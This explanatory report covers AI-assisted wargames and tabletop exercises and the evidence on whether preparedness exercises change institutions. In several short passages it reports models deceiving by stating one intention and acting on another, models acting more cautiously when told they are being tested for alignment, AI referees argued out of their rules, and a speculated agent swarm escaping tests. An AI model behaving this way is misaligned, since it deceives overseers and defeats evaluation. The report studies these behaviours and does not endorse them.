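Organisers can use language models in three ways. The first is as players, in roles people would otherwise fill, as Red Kraken did for Beijing. In *Playing the Adversary* (2026), from the National Security Institute at George Mason University, NATO defence attachés faced an AI-powered adversary over five turns covering about 24 hours of an Arctic crisis. The organisers assessed whether the adversary's behaviour resembled known Russian practice.

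A model can also act as the game master and determine the results of the players' actions. This saves work, but it does not produce an interaction failure. If the model writes that the hospitals run out of a drug, it has made up the failure, as a human author would.

The third use is as a population, in which many agents stand for members of the public or for AI systems that organisations have deployed. Each agent has its own information and makes its own decisions, so a failure can come from the way those decisions combine. Agents are easier to make realistic when they stand for software than when they imitate a person such as a minister, because the model playing a hospital's ordering agent could be the same product that the hospital uses, with the same instructions.

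### From a decision to the next inject

With live agents, one cycle of the hospital exercise could work like this:

1. The players at the health ministry publish an announcement asking hospitals to keep "adequate" stocks.
2. The organisers' software sends the announcement to fifty ordering agents. Each agent also sees its own hospital's stock and the latest forecast, but nothing about the other 49 hospitals.
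3. Each agent places an order and gives a short reason. One may take "adequate" to mean ten days' stock and another thirty.
4. An ordinary program applies the supplier's rule for filling orders, subtracts what patients use and calculates each hospital's stock that evening.
5. The software repeats steps 2 to 4 for each day until the next turn.
6. Each player receives only the information that their organisation would have. The ministry might learn that nine hospitals have stopped accepting new patients, and this report is the next inject.

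The organisers did not write that inject, although they did choose the forecast, the supplier's rule and what each agent could see. An ordinary program needs to do the arithmetic in step 4, because a language model might lose track of the stock or invent deliveries. The organisers also need a written inject in reserve, since the agents may order sensibly and cause no crisis.

Software can save the state of the exercise after each turn. Organisers can then rerun the days after the ministry's announcement to see whether the shortage was a fluke, or change the announcement to see whether a different one would have prevented it.

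### A chess robot and two fictional countries

*Open-Ended Wargames with Large Language Models* (Hogan and Brennen, 2024) presents Snow Globe, a program in which language models can fill every role in a written exercise. Earlier studies had mostly made models choose from a list of moves, but Snow Globe's players can propose anything. A moderator agent combines their plans into a story about what happens next. Hogan and Brennen got events that no player had ordered just by adding "Include unexpected consequences" to the moderator's instructions.

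In one game, several leaders of a breakaway province changed sides. The game master had added this as a plot twist. Nothing in the players' plans explained it, so a player could not have learned from it which decision to avoid.

Hogan and Brennen also automated HAIWIRE, an open-source tabletop exercise about AI incidents in which players draw a random incident and then random injects. In their example, a company's chess-playing robot fractures the finger of its seven-year-old opponent. Employees are then furious because most learned about it online or from outsiders. One language model played the company's whole management and proposed six measures after the accident, including an apology and a possible recall, and four more after the employees complained. The measures were sensible, but the model never had to choose between them or argue with a colleague about the cost.

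A full game of HAIWIRE takes a small group of people 20 minutes or more, while the simulation took less than one minute. But people had written the incident and the injects, and the simulation used a single model with no other agents to interact with.

In their other test, two fictional countries disputed a province. Hogan and Brennen ran each pairing of leaders 20 times. War broke out in one run when both leaders were "doves", in four when one was a "hawk", and in 14 when both were hawks. They concluded that repeated runs can reveal how leaders' personalities affect outcomes. However, the doves were told to avoid war at all costs, while the hawks were allowed to start or risk one, so the result mainly confirms that the models followed instructions. With only 20 runs, the estimate is also imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for the chance of war between two hawks runs from 46% to 88%.

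### What emergency planners trusted

In *What Makes LLM Agent Simulations Useful for Policy Practice?*, Li, Das and Shirado (2025) report evidence from people who might use such a simulation. They worked with a university's emergency team for 16 months, mainly with five of its members, and built five versions of a simulation.

The first simulation had 100 agents playing students who discussed an official lockdown announcement online. The planners cared about misinformation but doubted the simulation because they could not compare it with what people write in private chats. The researchers then simulated a stadium evacuation during the graduation ceremony, an event the planners could observe every year.

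The second version had 500 agents who all moved at the same speed, and a planner asked about people with disabilities. The third had 3,000 agents, a realistic stadium and volunteers who directed the crowd. The planners noticed that congestion started well before the exits, and used recordings of the simulation to train real volunteers. They had found ordinary tabletop exercises too abstract for this. One complained that such exercises involve "a kind of blank human" and implicitly treat everyone as behaving the same way.

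The researchers then watched the real ceremony. More than half of those present were family and friends, and the worst congestion formed where students went to find them. The simulation had missed this because it included no families. A simulation with thousands of agents can produce a traffic jam that nobody planned, but it cannot show the effects of a group the designers left out.

The fourth version added families and had about 13,000 agents. Three planners judged that it matched a normal ceremony, so they trusted the fifth version enough to use it for bad weather and bomb threats. Opening an unused exit cut the time 80% of the agents took to leave by 23%, while moving the volunteers made little difference. The university began a formal review of the exit. The planners adopted proposals to give volunteers new guidance for local threats and to use different procedures for different emergencies.

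This is good evidence that officials will use a simulation they helped to shape, but it does not show that the simulation was accurate about emergencies. People leaving a ceremony on a normal day can confirm the layout and the usual routes, but not how a crowd reacts to a bomb threat. Li and colleagues warn that users may overlook errors as their trust grows. They have not yet compared their system with conventional crowd models, which might have found the same exit without language models.

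Organisers of an AI exercise could copy the method by first simulating an ordinary month of hospital orders and comparing the results with real records. They could not do this for an exercise about a rogue AI, because there are no records of a comparable ordinary period.

### Do language models play like people?

*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024), the largest comparison with experts, had 214 national security experts play a crisis near Taiwan in 48 teams. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o simulated teams in the same crisis, with 80 games for each set-up. By the second of the two moves, an American AI weapon had misfired and caused Chinese casualties. Teams could choose from 21 actions across both moves.

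GPT-3.5 matched the experts on 16 of the 21 actions, GPT-4 on ten and GPT-4o on nine. A match means that the difference in how often they chose an action was not statistically significant, which is a weak form of agreement when there are only 48 human teams. Still, it is striking that GPT-4o, the most capable of the three models, matched the experts on the fewest actions.

The models simulated discussions less well than choices. Each model wrote the whole team's conversation, and its characters made short statements and rarely disagreed, a pattern that Lamparth and colleagues call "farcical harmony". Instructions stressing that the players had to reach agreement through discussion did not help. Longer discussions led to more aggressive choices. Describing every player as a strict pacifist or an aggressive sociopath made no significant difference. Hogan and Brennen's hawks and doves did behave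 differently, perhaps because their descriptions included each leader's aims as well as their personality.

In *Artificial Instinct*, Jaffer and Jones (2024) gave a crisis over a disabled American destroyer to one committee of people and one run by GPT-4. Because there was only one committee of each kind, any difference between them could be due to chance.

Newer models have had less testing against people. In *LLMs as Strategic Actors*, Solopova, Skorik and colleagues (2026) compared six models, including ChatGPT 5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, with groups of students in four simulations. The models made the same choice as the students in 25% to 54% of 63 first-round decisions, but in only 16% to 33% of 45 second-round decisions. Each decision had three to six options, so random choices would match the students' roughly 17% to 33% of the time, and the models did no better than that in the second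 round.

This may not mean that the models understood the crisis less well as it developed. The students discussed the results of the first round before making their second choices, whereas under the published instructions each model had to answer both rounds in one reply. The study also does not show how often two groups of students would have agreed with each other. The models agreed with one another only slightly more than they did with the students (0.41 against 0.39, where 1 is perfect agreement).

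In *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played leaders in 21 nuclear crises over 329 turns, with no human players. The models sometimes announced one intention and acted on another without instructions to deceive, although the game made this easy by asking separately for a public signal and a private action. No model made a concession or withdrew. Deadlines also changed the results. Claude won all its games against other models when there was no deadline but only a third of those with one, while GPT-5.2 won none without a deadline and 75% with one.

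If real governments sometimes back down, an exercise with these models would never show players how that happens. Payne accepts that such simulations are useful only if researchers calibrate them against human reasoning. War on the Rocks (2026) goes further and calls it a "category error" to treat games between models as wargames, because wargames exist to study how people think. That is a strong objection to replacing ministers with models, but a much weaker one when the models stand for ordering agents or the trading agents in Project Logos, because the exercise then studies how software behaves.

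### A referee that changes its mind

In *Thumb on the scale*, Epstein (2026) tested language models as game masters in an exercise about the Hugging Face break-in. Each player states how likely an action is to succeed. The game master turns this into a target number, and a roll of a 20-sided die decides the result. Epstein took 378 actions from nine games, kept the die rolls and changed only the game master.

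In one example, a player claims a 60% chance and the die shows 10. The rulebook sets the target at 9 and adds 2 to the roll, so the action succeeds. When Gemini 3.1 Pro is allowed to set the target, it uses 12 and adds nothing to the roll, so the same action fails.

Epstein also gave the same actions to the same model a second time. When the model could only adjust the rulebook's target, 3% to 6% of the outcomes changed. When it set the target itself, 14% to 16% changed. Each game had 42 actions, so if an organiser reran a game in which the model set the target, about six outcomes would change even if the players took the same actions.

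Some findings varied more than others when Epstein changed or repeated the referee. A new generation of AI agents resumed the work of the previous one in six of the nine games under the rulebook, and in all nine under a panel of four models. This finding depended on only 15 rulings, and the count changed whenever Epstein repeated a referee. The finding that players adopted a condition on releasing future agents depended on 190 rulings and held in all nine games with almost every referee.

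Totals can hide the problem because changes in opposite directions cancel out. The panel changed 40 outcomes, but the number of successful actions rose only from 271 to 279. The models on the panel could answer "not sure", but none did in 1,511 rulings, so their answers gave no warning either.

The test cannot show which rulings were right, because no human experts judged the same actions. It does suggest that organisers should give an AI referee a rulebook and count how many rulings each conclusion depends on.

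Players may also talk an AI referee into a favourable ruling. *Assessing Rule Adherence of LLM Adjudicators in Call of Cthulhu TRPG* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 models as referees of a horror role-playing game in which players tried to argue their way around the rules. Arguments that merely sounded logical worked best, and newer models were not reliably harder to fool. In an exercise for ministers, an AI referee might let a bad plan succeed because the player argued for it persuasively.

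### Is an unscripted failure real?

The main advantage of software agents is that they can repeat an exercise many times. If a failure occurs in 1% of runs, four sessions would have a 4% chance of producing it at least once, while 300 runs would have a 95% chance. Organisers could never assemble 300 groups of officials. *AgentBnB* (2025), which describes a cybersecurity exercise supported by language models, also notes that traditional tabletops restrict improvisation and need a lot of work from facilitators.

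As with games between people, repeating a game between software agents does not show how likely a real crisis is. Even the share of runs that end in a shortage may change a lot if the organisers reword the agents' instructions.

Chupilkin (2026), in *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, asked 20 models how willing they were to start a war on a scale from 0 to 100. Adding one sentence, which told the models that they were being tested for alignment with human values, lowered the average from about 21 to 7, and all 20 models became less willing. The chance of success had the most influence on the answers of 17 models without the sentence, while civilian casualties had the most influence on 12 with it. An agent told that it is in an exercise might therefore behave more cautiously than the same agent in real use, although Chupilkin did not test that.

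*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) asked eight models for advice in 151 scenarios and collected about 380,000 answers. When a model answered the same question about escalation five times, with the options in random order, all five answers agreed only 43% of the time. An organiser who ran such a scenario once could easily mistake a chance answer for the model's usual advice. Seven of the eight models also chose nuclear threats or attacks most often when they were advising North Korea.

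Fifty ordering agents that share a model may all raise their orders together, which is realistic only if the hospitals buy from one provider. If the hospitals use ten different products, the organisers have created the herding themselves. Giving the agents different personalities may not solve this, since personality descriptions had no significant effect on the simulated teams in the Taiwan crisis. The organisers would do better to find out which products the hospitals use and run the same mix.

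Before organisers show a failure to officials, they can test whether it came from the interaction:

- They can run the same days again and see how often the shortage returns.
- They can reword the announcement without changing its meaning, and remove any mention of an exercise or test.
- They can replace the model with one from another company.
- They can give each hospital its own supplier. If the shortage remains, competition between the hospitals did not cause it.

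The organisers should then ask people who order drugs for hospitals to check the record for any step that could not happen in practice. A rare failure that passes these checks is worth rehearsing, but the organisers should tell players how many runs they searched to find it. Otherwise players may mistake a disaster that occurred in three of 1,000 runs for a forecast.

Organisers could also run the agents for several weeks before the exercise instead of during it, pick a recurring failure and turn it into an ordinary script. This would be safer and easier to facilitate, but the script would cover only the decisions its authors expected. Live agents are worth the extra effort when a minister's wording might change what fifty ordering agents do next.

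## Do exercises make people and organisations better prepared?

Simulating a drug shortage makes real hospitals safer only if somebody changes something afterwards, whether the shortage comes from a script or from fifty live AI agents. AI exercises are too recent to show how often such changes follow. Health and disaster agencies have run exercises for much longer, and some later faced almost exactly the event they had rehearsed.

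### Why satisfaction is easier to show than performance

An exercise can please its players, teach them something, lead their organisation to change its plans, or help it perform better in a real emergency. These outcomes roughly match the four levels of the Kirkpatrick model, a common way to evaluate training. *Disaster preparedness knowledge and experiences among nurses during a competitive tabletop exercise* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used the model to assess a four-and-a-half-hour tabletop competition for 90 Chinese nurses.

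| Outcome | How evaluators measure it | When they can know |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction | A questionnaire after play | The same day |
| Knowledge and confidence | Tests and self-ratings before and after | The same day, or weeks later |
| Changed plans | A check of what the organisation did about each gap | Months or years later |
| Performance in a real event | Response times, harm done, official inquiries | Perhaps never |

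Satisfaction and confidence are easy to show because players can fill in a form before they leave. *Preparing for the next respiratory pathogen pandemic* describes tabletop exercises in four countries. In the Cook Islands and Mongolia, more than 85% of players agreed at the end of the exercise that they were now better prepared for a health emergency, but their governments had not yet had time to change anything.

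A knowledge test is better evidence because it has right answers. *Major challenges and barriers for successful management of health exercises in emergencies* describes an Indonesian study in which Syahirul Alim and colleagues tested people's knowledge before and after training. They also observed a disaster drill with a performance checklist and interviewed participants. The training improved preparedness on these measures, although performance in a drill may differ from performance in a real disaster.

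Performance in real events is hard to study because large emergencies are rare. The United States has spent well over $20 billion on health security since 2002, but *A Conceptual Framework to Measure Systems' Performance during Emergency Preparedness Exercises* finds mostly anecdotal evidence that responses have improved. Suppose exercises raised the share of responses that go well from 50% to 65%, which would be a large improvement. To have an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% significance level, researchers would need about 170 emergencies with a prior exercise and 170 without one, and there have not been that many comparable pandemics.

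Some cyberattacks happen often enough for a company to measure whether training helps. It can send its staff harmless imitations of phishing emails and compare how many people click before and after training. But this tests the habits of individual employees. It provides little evidence of whether the directors would cope with an attack that disabled every system at once, which they may never face.

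### What reviews and trials have found

Skryabina and colleagues (2017) reviewed 86 studies of health emergency exercises, about three-quarters of them American. Players commonly felt better prepared and understood their own and their partners' roles better. Organisations most often reported that an exercise had exposed gaps in their plans or let them share lessons. An exposed gap counts as a benefit in this research even if nobody closes it. Only a few studies looked at whether people later worked differently or handled a real emergency better, and the evidence on long-term effects is very limited, according to the review.

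Another review, *Enhancing the design, conduct and evaluation of public health emergency preparedness exercises*, searched 439 records and found only 15 studies that met its criteria for public health agencies. One of them covered 31 tabletops that RAND researchers developed with American health departments. Its evidence came from players' self-evaluations, feedback forms, debriefings and after-action reports, so it is more useful for learning how to run an exercise than for judging whether exercises work.

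The best controlled evidence is on courses for individuals rather than tabletop exercises for organisations. *Training Nurses for Disasters* describes a randomised trial by Lin and colleagues with 100 nurses in Taiwan. A two-day course improved readiness, and the improvement lasted up to 12 weeks. Without random assignment, keen nurses might have chosen the course and made it look more effective than it was.

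Other studies in that review show why the choice of measure matters. After Kalanlar added a disaster module to the curriculum of 150 Turkish nursing students, the share who felt confident rose from 23.3% to 88%. Koca and colleagues trained 235 students, whose ratings of their own preparedness rose by 33.1%. Xia and colleagues gave 63 Chinese students a seven-hour course and found clear gains in knowledge and skills but little change in attitudes. Students who feel more confident may also have become more competent, but confidence scores alone cannot establish that.

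Even 12 weeks is short compared with the wait for a disaster, and many of the trained people may change jobs before one happens. Results are also hard to compare across exercises. Skryabina, Riley and Amlôt point out that evaluators lack reliable, validated tools for judging an exercise.

A review by Ratwatte, Skryabina and colleagues (2025), *Benefits of low-fidelity simulations like Emergo Train System (ETS) for healthcare providers*, found that simple simulations can teach hospital staff many of the same things as full-scale exercises, at much lower cost. This is somewhat encouraging for organisers of tabletops. A government that can afford either one large exercise or several small ones may lose little by choosing the small ones, at least for training people. With either kind, the gaps an exercise reveals will remain unless someone acts on the findings.

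### Hurricane Pam and the missing buses

In July 2004, more than 300 people from federal, state and local agencies worked through an invented storm called Hurricane Pam. In the scenario, the slow-moving hurricane floods New Orleans, kills 67,000 people and leaves at least 200,000 others still needing to get out. Thirteen months later, Hurricane Katrina flooded the city.

*Hurricane Pam*, a chapter of the US Senate's inquiry into Katrina, describes an exercise that was short of money from the start. Louisiana officials asked FEMA to fund a hurricane plan in August 2000, but the money for the exercise arrived only in 2004. FEMA then judged the proposal too expensive, so the state cut six topics, including evacuation before the storm. Witnesses told the Senate that other studies and plans already covered evacuation, but that hardly anyone had planned for the aftermath.

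That was a reasonable use of a small budget, but it left an important decision unrehearsed. According to the House Select Committee's *A Failure of Initiative*, officials had adequate warning 56 hours before Katrina made landfall but did not order everyone out of New Orleans until 19 hours before.

Exercises usually test an existing plan. The planners had only six weeks to prepare, too little time to write a plan first, so they used the exercise to produce one. A 120-page draft was ready two weeks after the July sessions. FEMA then postponed a follow-up session because it could not find $15,000 for travel, about 1% of the $1.5 million it had committed to the project by August 2005.

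When players met again in July 2005, they focused on buses. They wanted agencies to have 600 buses and 1,200 drivers in place 50 hours before a storm, but reported that this part of the planning was less than 10% complete. New Orleans had reserved buses but lacked qualified drivers. No level of government arranged the transport, and the contractor delivered a draft transport plan two days before Katrina struck.

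The exercise did help in other ways. Rescuers used its method of taking people from the water to high ground, where others would pick them up and take them to medical centres. They saved thousands of people this way, but many then waited there for days without food or water because there was no transport to take them further.

Madhu Beriwal, whose company ran the exercise, told senators it had helped save lives. Eric Tolbert, FEMA's former head of response, also thought things would have gone worse without it. Both had worked on the project, so they were hardly neutral, but the Senate also found, in *Hurricane Katrina*, that the draft plans had some success. This is good evidence that even an unfinished plan can be useful, although nobody can say how many people would have died without it.

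### Exercise Cygnus and the board that stopped meeting

In October 2016, over 950 people in Britain took part in Exercise Cygnus, a three-day rehearsal for an influenza pandemic. In the scenario, the virus infected up to half the population and caused 200,000 to 400,000 extra deaths. The official report concluded that the country's plans and capabilities could not cope with a severe pandemic, and it listed 22 detailed lessons. It found, among other things, that neither hospitals nor social care could expand enough, and that hospitals planned to move patients into a care system that might not be able to take them.

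According to *Module 1*, the first report of the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (Hallett, 2024), ministers discussed pandemic flu in February 2017 without mentioning the conclusion that the plans were inadequate. They did ask officials to consider keeping non-essential workers at home, plan for several kinds of pandemic, and look at more radical ways to stop a virus from spreading. A new Pandemic Flu Readiness Board left all three requests out of its work plan.

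The board produced a draft emergency law and some plans for managing deaths, but it did not update the national pandemic strategy, which dated from 2011, or finish plans to expand health and social care. In June 2020, with the real pandemic under way, work on 14 of the 22 lessons was still incomplete.

Hallett concludes that the board would have missed its deadline even without Operation Yellowhammer, the government's preparations for leaving the European Union without a deal. Officials often blamed the delay on Yellowhammer, which did take staff away, and the board did not meet for a year from November 2018. But the work was already late. A senior official had warned in August 2017 that the Department of Health had not committed enough people, and by April 2018 ministers had moved the next progress report to early 2019, a year after the original deadline for finishing everything.

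Ministers told the inquiry that Yellowhammer had also helped, because the government had recruited about 15,000 people whom it could move to the pandemic response and had learned more about the supply of medicines. Preparing for one emergency can help with another, but these benefits did not make up for the missing plan for social care.

### Crimson Contagion and the five months before COVID-19

The American exercise came much closer to the event. From January to August 2019, officials rehearsed their response to a new strain of bird flu spreading from China. Pulse's *Before virus outbreak, a cascade of warnings went unheeded* reports that the scenario forecast 110 million Americans ill, 7.7 million in hospital and 586,000 dead. The series began with tabletops and ended with a four-day functional exercise involving 19 federal departments and agencies, 12 states and 87 hospitals.

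The *Crimson Contagion 2019 Functional Exercise After-Action Report* (2020), by the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), identifies gaps in pandemic preparedness. HHS was supposed to lead the response but could not give tasks to other departments. A pandemic did not count as a major disaster under the relevant law, so the federal disaster fund would probably be unavailable. HHS would need more than $10 billion immediately to secure vaccines and supplies, and the United States could not make enough masks, needles or vaccines itself.

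HHS and FEMA used different information systems and both sent briefings to the White House, so players could not tell which briefings were official. States did not know how to ask for supplies, or why Washington had refused some of their requests. Senior groups did manage to meet online, and HHS reported progress in coordinating with other departments during the exercise.

There was little time to fix the rest. The report's covering letter is dated 9 December 2019. American health officials learned of the outbreak in China three weeks later, on 30 December, according to the Senate's homeland security committee (HSGAC, 2022). No government could have built mask factories in that time. HuffPost, citing The New York Times, reported that the Trump administration did little about many of the lessons.

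But many of the problems were not new. HHS had designed the series in response to lessons from the 2009 influenza pandemic and the Ebola and Zika outbreaks. In *Biodefense* (2021), GAO, which audits the government for Congress, counted 74 interagency exercises on biological threats from 2009 to 2019. It found that the agencies did not routinely study the results together to look for recurring problems. The short interval before COVID-19 explains why they didn't fix a gap found in August 2019, but not why they hadn't fixed those that earlier exercises and outbreaks had exposed.

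### Can an exercise make people too confident?

Exercises could be worse than useless if they left people feeling safe without making them safer. Britain provides some evidence of this. Matt Hancock, who became health secretary in 2018, told the inquiry that he was reassured to hear about Cygnus and the readiness board, because he thought a properly resourced structure was dealing with the problems. In 2019, many people in Britain and abroad thought the country was among the best prepared in the world.

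However, the Cygnus report had given ministers no reason for confidence. Hancock was reassured because a follow-up programme existed, so he needed a list of what it had not finished. Real events can also create a false sense of security. Hallett thinks the mild influenza pandemic of 2009 did so in British governments, although reviewers had warned that a more severe virus would overwhelm health workers.

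American officials also expressed more confidence than their findings justified. In the letter that introduced the Crimson Contagion report, the assistant secretary in charge of the exercise listed the missing powers, money and supplies, but also praised a commitment that "will translate into lives saved when we encounter a severe pandemic".

Confidence can help, since people who know their role may act sooner, but it becomes dangerous when nobody compares it with performance. Organisers could ask players to predict how long a task will take and then have them do it. For example, if a ministry says it can find out within an hour how much of a drug fifty hospitals hold, the organisers can ask it to get the figure that afternoon.

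### Rehearsing the wrong disaster

Exercise Cygnus covered influenza, and its scenario began in the seventh week, when the virus was already widespread, so players could not practise stopping it. No British exercise before 2020 tested mass testing, mass contact tracing or a lockdown. The starting point matters for AI exercises too, because an exercise that begins after investigators have identified the faulty agents cannot test whether anyone would have noticed them.

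In February 2016, eight months before Cygnus, Britain rehearsed a coronavirus outbreak in Exercise Alice, which simulated 50 confirmed cases of Middle East respiratory syndrome (MERS). Players asked how South Korea had handled its MERS outbreak the year before, when it quarantined about 17,000 people. The exercise produced 12 actions, including a briefing on South Korea and a comparison of quarantine with voluntary isolation. The Department of Health didn't assign any of the actions to anyone, and officials never completed the briefing or the comparison.

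Nobody in the department considered the two exercises together and asked how Britain would stop a new virus that was as infectious as influenza but had no vaccine. They could have asked this without predicting COVID-19. An outside group whose job was to challenge the scenarios might have asked it, and Hallett recommends having one for every pandemic exercise.

Planning for one event can also make officials slow to respond to another. The House committee wrote that officials before Katrina seemed to be "waiting for the disaster that fit their plans". This criticism applies poorly to the Hurricane Pam exercise, whose planners had foreseen the flood, the stranded people and the failing hospital generators. The agencies still had not arranged buses.

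South Korea and Taiwan offer the best answer to the worry about preparing for the wrong event. After MERS, South Korea added isolation beds and built a network of laboratories that could expand testing quickly. Taiwan had learned similar lessons from SARS, another coronavirus disease. Both drew on these preparations against COVID-19 in early 2020, although they had prepared for different viruses. Their lessons came from real outbreaks, which may be more persuasive than exercises, and other differences between countries also affected the results. Still, a laboratory that can test for several diseases is useful even if planners prepared for a different one.

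Acting on much of what was learned from Cygnus would also have helped against COVID-19, because a country needs enough care workers and protective equipment in both influenza and coronavirus pandemics. The narrow scenario explains why Britain had no plan for mass quarantine, but not why the work on social care remained unfinished.

### What helps an exercise lead to change

The evidence for the following practices comes mainly from inquiries into failures, not from trials. Inquiries are good at finding the step that somebody missed, but because they examine disasters, they may overlook organisations that missed the same step and were lucky. Still, the same few omissions recur often enough that avoiding them seems worth the modest effort.

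Each fix needs a named owner and a deadline, as Exercise Alice showed. Hallett recommends that British governments publish a report within three months of an exercise and, within six, an action plan listing what each body will do. An owner also needs money and staff. Whoever commissions an exercise could set aside part of the budget for follow-up, so that a lack of $15,000 for travel does not delay a plan for a whole city.

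Someone outside the responsible department should then check progress. Hallett wants each government to report to its legislature at least every three years, with timetables for accepted recommendations and an explanation of the costs of leaving a risk alone. Publication would also help the people who have to carry out the plans. Only eight of 42 local resilience forums, the partnerships that coordinate local emergency services, took part in Cygnus. The association representing local councils got the Cygnus report only after another organisation went to court in 2020, and it didn't learn of Alice until 2022. Its chief executive said knowing about the possible need for quarantine would have changed local planning.

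Organisers have good reasons to keep some findings secret, especially in cybersecurity, where a list of unfixed weaknesses would help attackers. Hallett allows an exception for national security. Even then, organisers can send the details to those who must act on them and publish a summary of how many fixes are late.

Counting completed fixes can mislead, however. A draft law and a larger care workforce each count as one item, but the law is much easier to finish. Hallett also found that British officials produced plans and guidance instead of the laboratories and staff the plans required. A fix should therefore describe a result that people can test. For example, "Improve information sharing" is too vague to test and could be replaced with "By 1 June, the ministry can obtain stock figures from all fifty hospitals within two hours."

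A repeat test can show whether a fix works, but repetition alone is not enough. British exercises between 2003 and 2016 kept revealing the same problems with testing, contact tracing, isolation and hospital capacity. Organisers of a new exercise should first check the failures found in earlier ones, preferably with different players, so that the result does not depend on one person's memory.

Hallett recommends a national pandemic exercise at least every three years. AI agents and the companies that supply them may change too quickly for that interval, but small tests could be run more often because they don't need 950 people. For example, an official could phone the ministry on an ordinary working day, ask for the hospitals' stock figures, and time how long they take to arrive.

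## What have AI exercises changed so far?

No public inquiry has examined AI exercises the way inquiries examined the rehearsals before Katrina and COVID-19. Outsiders have to judge what the exercises changed from organisations' own accounts and the order of events. The evidence is strongest when an organisation says that an exercise led to a change. A link is plausible when a change closely matches what players found and some of the same people worked on the exercise and the change. A change that simply came later should not be credited to the exercise, because AI policy has moved quickly for many other reasons.

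The clearest case is in the US, where the cybersecurity agency CISA held two AI exercises with companies in 2024 and published a playbook in January 2025.

### From Reston to a playbook

On 13 June 2024, more than 50 AI experts from government agencies and companies met at a Microsoft building in Reston, Virginia. CISA called the four-hour session the federal government's first tabletop exercise with the private sector on AI security incidents. Its Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, a planning partnership with companies, ran the event. The companies included OpenAI and Nvidia, according to Axios' *Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia join feds for first AI attack simulation* (2024). Participants could therefore ask an AI developer how it would respond, which nobody could do in RAND's Robot Insurgency.

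At the time, CISA said only that the scenario was a cybersecurity incident involving a system that used AI, but it later posted the scenario on its website. Clayton Romans, associate director of the collaborative, told Axios that the scenario explored "threats we are seeing now", so the exercise was practice for a known type of problem.

According to CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series*, the agency wanted to learn what companies and governments could usefully tell each other during an incident, how companies would handle a multi-stage one, and where their plans needed work. In the second exercise, AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure tried out a draft of the playbook. This order made sense because the first exercise could show what a plan needed to cover before the second tested whether the draft covered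 it.

The finished playbook explains how AI developers, providers and users can voluntarily share information about incidents, according to CISA. It also defines an AI cybersecurity incident, roughly, as an event that without lawful authority threatens the confidentiality, integrity or availability of an AI system, of another system that the AI enables or creates, or of information stored on either.

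CISA itself links the exercises to the playbook, and they probably shaped it. But the agency's account of the series doesn't identify any passage that players changed, and CISA might have written a playbook anyway.

### Would companies share what they know?

Lucas, who appears to have taken part in one of the exercises, writes in *Thoughts* that CISA ran it very well and should hold more, but that "information sharing" was too broad a goal. A large group can include a company's customers, suppliers and competitors, and even public agencies sometimes struggle to share data with each other. Lucas suspected that companies already had ways to share information but thought the risks outweighed the benefits.

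Suppose a company discovers a flaw in its AI system. Reporting it would cost the company $1 million in legal trouble and lost business, but would save 20 other companies $200,000 each, or $4 million in all. The group as a whole would gain $3 million, but the company that reported the flaw would lose money even if the reporting procedure were clearer.

After the 2021 Colonial Pipeline incident, many companies similarly worried that giving federal agencies details could bring regulatory trouble or expose their data. An opinion piece in CyberScoop cites this history and argues that the playbook will succeed only if companies trust the government, and that this trust requires legal protections that work in practice, clear rules for handling what companies disclose, and secure channels.

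A tabletop exercise is a poor test of whether that trust exists, because a player who says "we would notify CISA within the hour" risks nothing. A real company's lawyers might take a week to agree. Facilitators could bring a real lawyer into the session and ask what the company would refuse to send.

### Has anyone used the playbook?

At least one other part of the government has used part of the playbook. In May 2026, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes technical standards for the US government, held a workshop on responding to AI incidents. *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026), the slides from the workshop, adopts the playbook's definition for attacks on AI systems and credits the playbook for it. This is a documented but modest effect of CISA's work. The definition may have come from CISA's lawyers rather than from anything a player said.

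The same slides list seven existing resources for the workshop to look at. The playbook is not among them, but the list covers only some of the available guidance, so the omission proves little.

One of the seven was a guidebook by In-Q-Tel, a non-profit that invests in technology for American intelligence agencies. In-Q-Tel (2026) presented it in a talk that also featured HAIWIRE, the short tabletop exercise about AI incidents that other researchers automated with language models. Presenting the two together isn't evidence that running HAIWIRE helped In-Q-Tel write the guidebook, though it plausibly did.

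When the playbook came out, CISA's director said the agency would update it regularly, but it does not seem to have published a new edition. In September 2025, eight months after publication, CISA's exercise page still described the playbook as not yet written. The outdated page suggests, though only weakly, that the playbook has been neglected and is not in regular use.

CISA has also become less prominent. Geller (2026), in *As the White House touts its AI task force*, reports that the agency was missing from public discussions of the government's new AI task force. Experts told him that without CISA, the task force could struggle to work with operators of critical infrastructure. Similar organisations tested the draft playbook, so the contacts made in the exercises may be of little use to the people now in charge.

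The agency has continued to address the subject, and on 30 November 2026 it issued an alert about tools that let attackers use AI agents (Zurier, 2026, *US agencies issue guidance on agentic offensive frameworks*). According to the alert, the tools make attacks faster and more numerous but don't change the attackers' methods or the weaknesses they look for. After the exercise, Lucas similarly doubted that an AI security incident was very different from an ordinary one. If that is right, old advice about detecting and containing break-ins remains useful even when nobody consults the AI playbook.

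A more serious problem is that the playbook's definition covers attacks on AI systems, but AI was the attacker in July 2026, when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. Raunak and Cihon put harm from misuse or malfunction in a separate category, for which NIST had to write its own working definition. It is unclear whether OpenAI or Hugging Face used the playbook that month, but much of what they faced was outside its main subject.

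### What do AI companies rehearse?

Curi reports that top executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies are privately working through what would happen after a catastrophe caused by AI. They expect a large event, most likely a cyberattack that cuts people off from financial services, the internet, or even power and water. The cause could be a swarm of agents that escapes from a company's tests, or a criminal who finds an unexpected use for a public model.

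The companies test themselves against worst-case scenarios, but they focus mainly on educating members of Congress before anything happens. Executives believe AI regulation has no chance of passing at the moment, and they want to influence the laws that politicians will turn to after the first disaster. Many people in the industry told Curi they expected a major event within six to 12 months, which would explain why the companies are in a hurry.

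The planners assume that Democrats would move fast to shut down AI and then run into difficulties. Much of the economy now depends on spending on AI infrastructure, and anyone can already download many open-weight models that could cause harm. These points are useful to governments too, but a lawmaker who hears them from an AI company should remember that the company has an interest in concluding that a shutdown would be hard.

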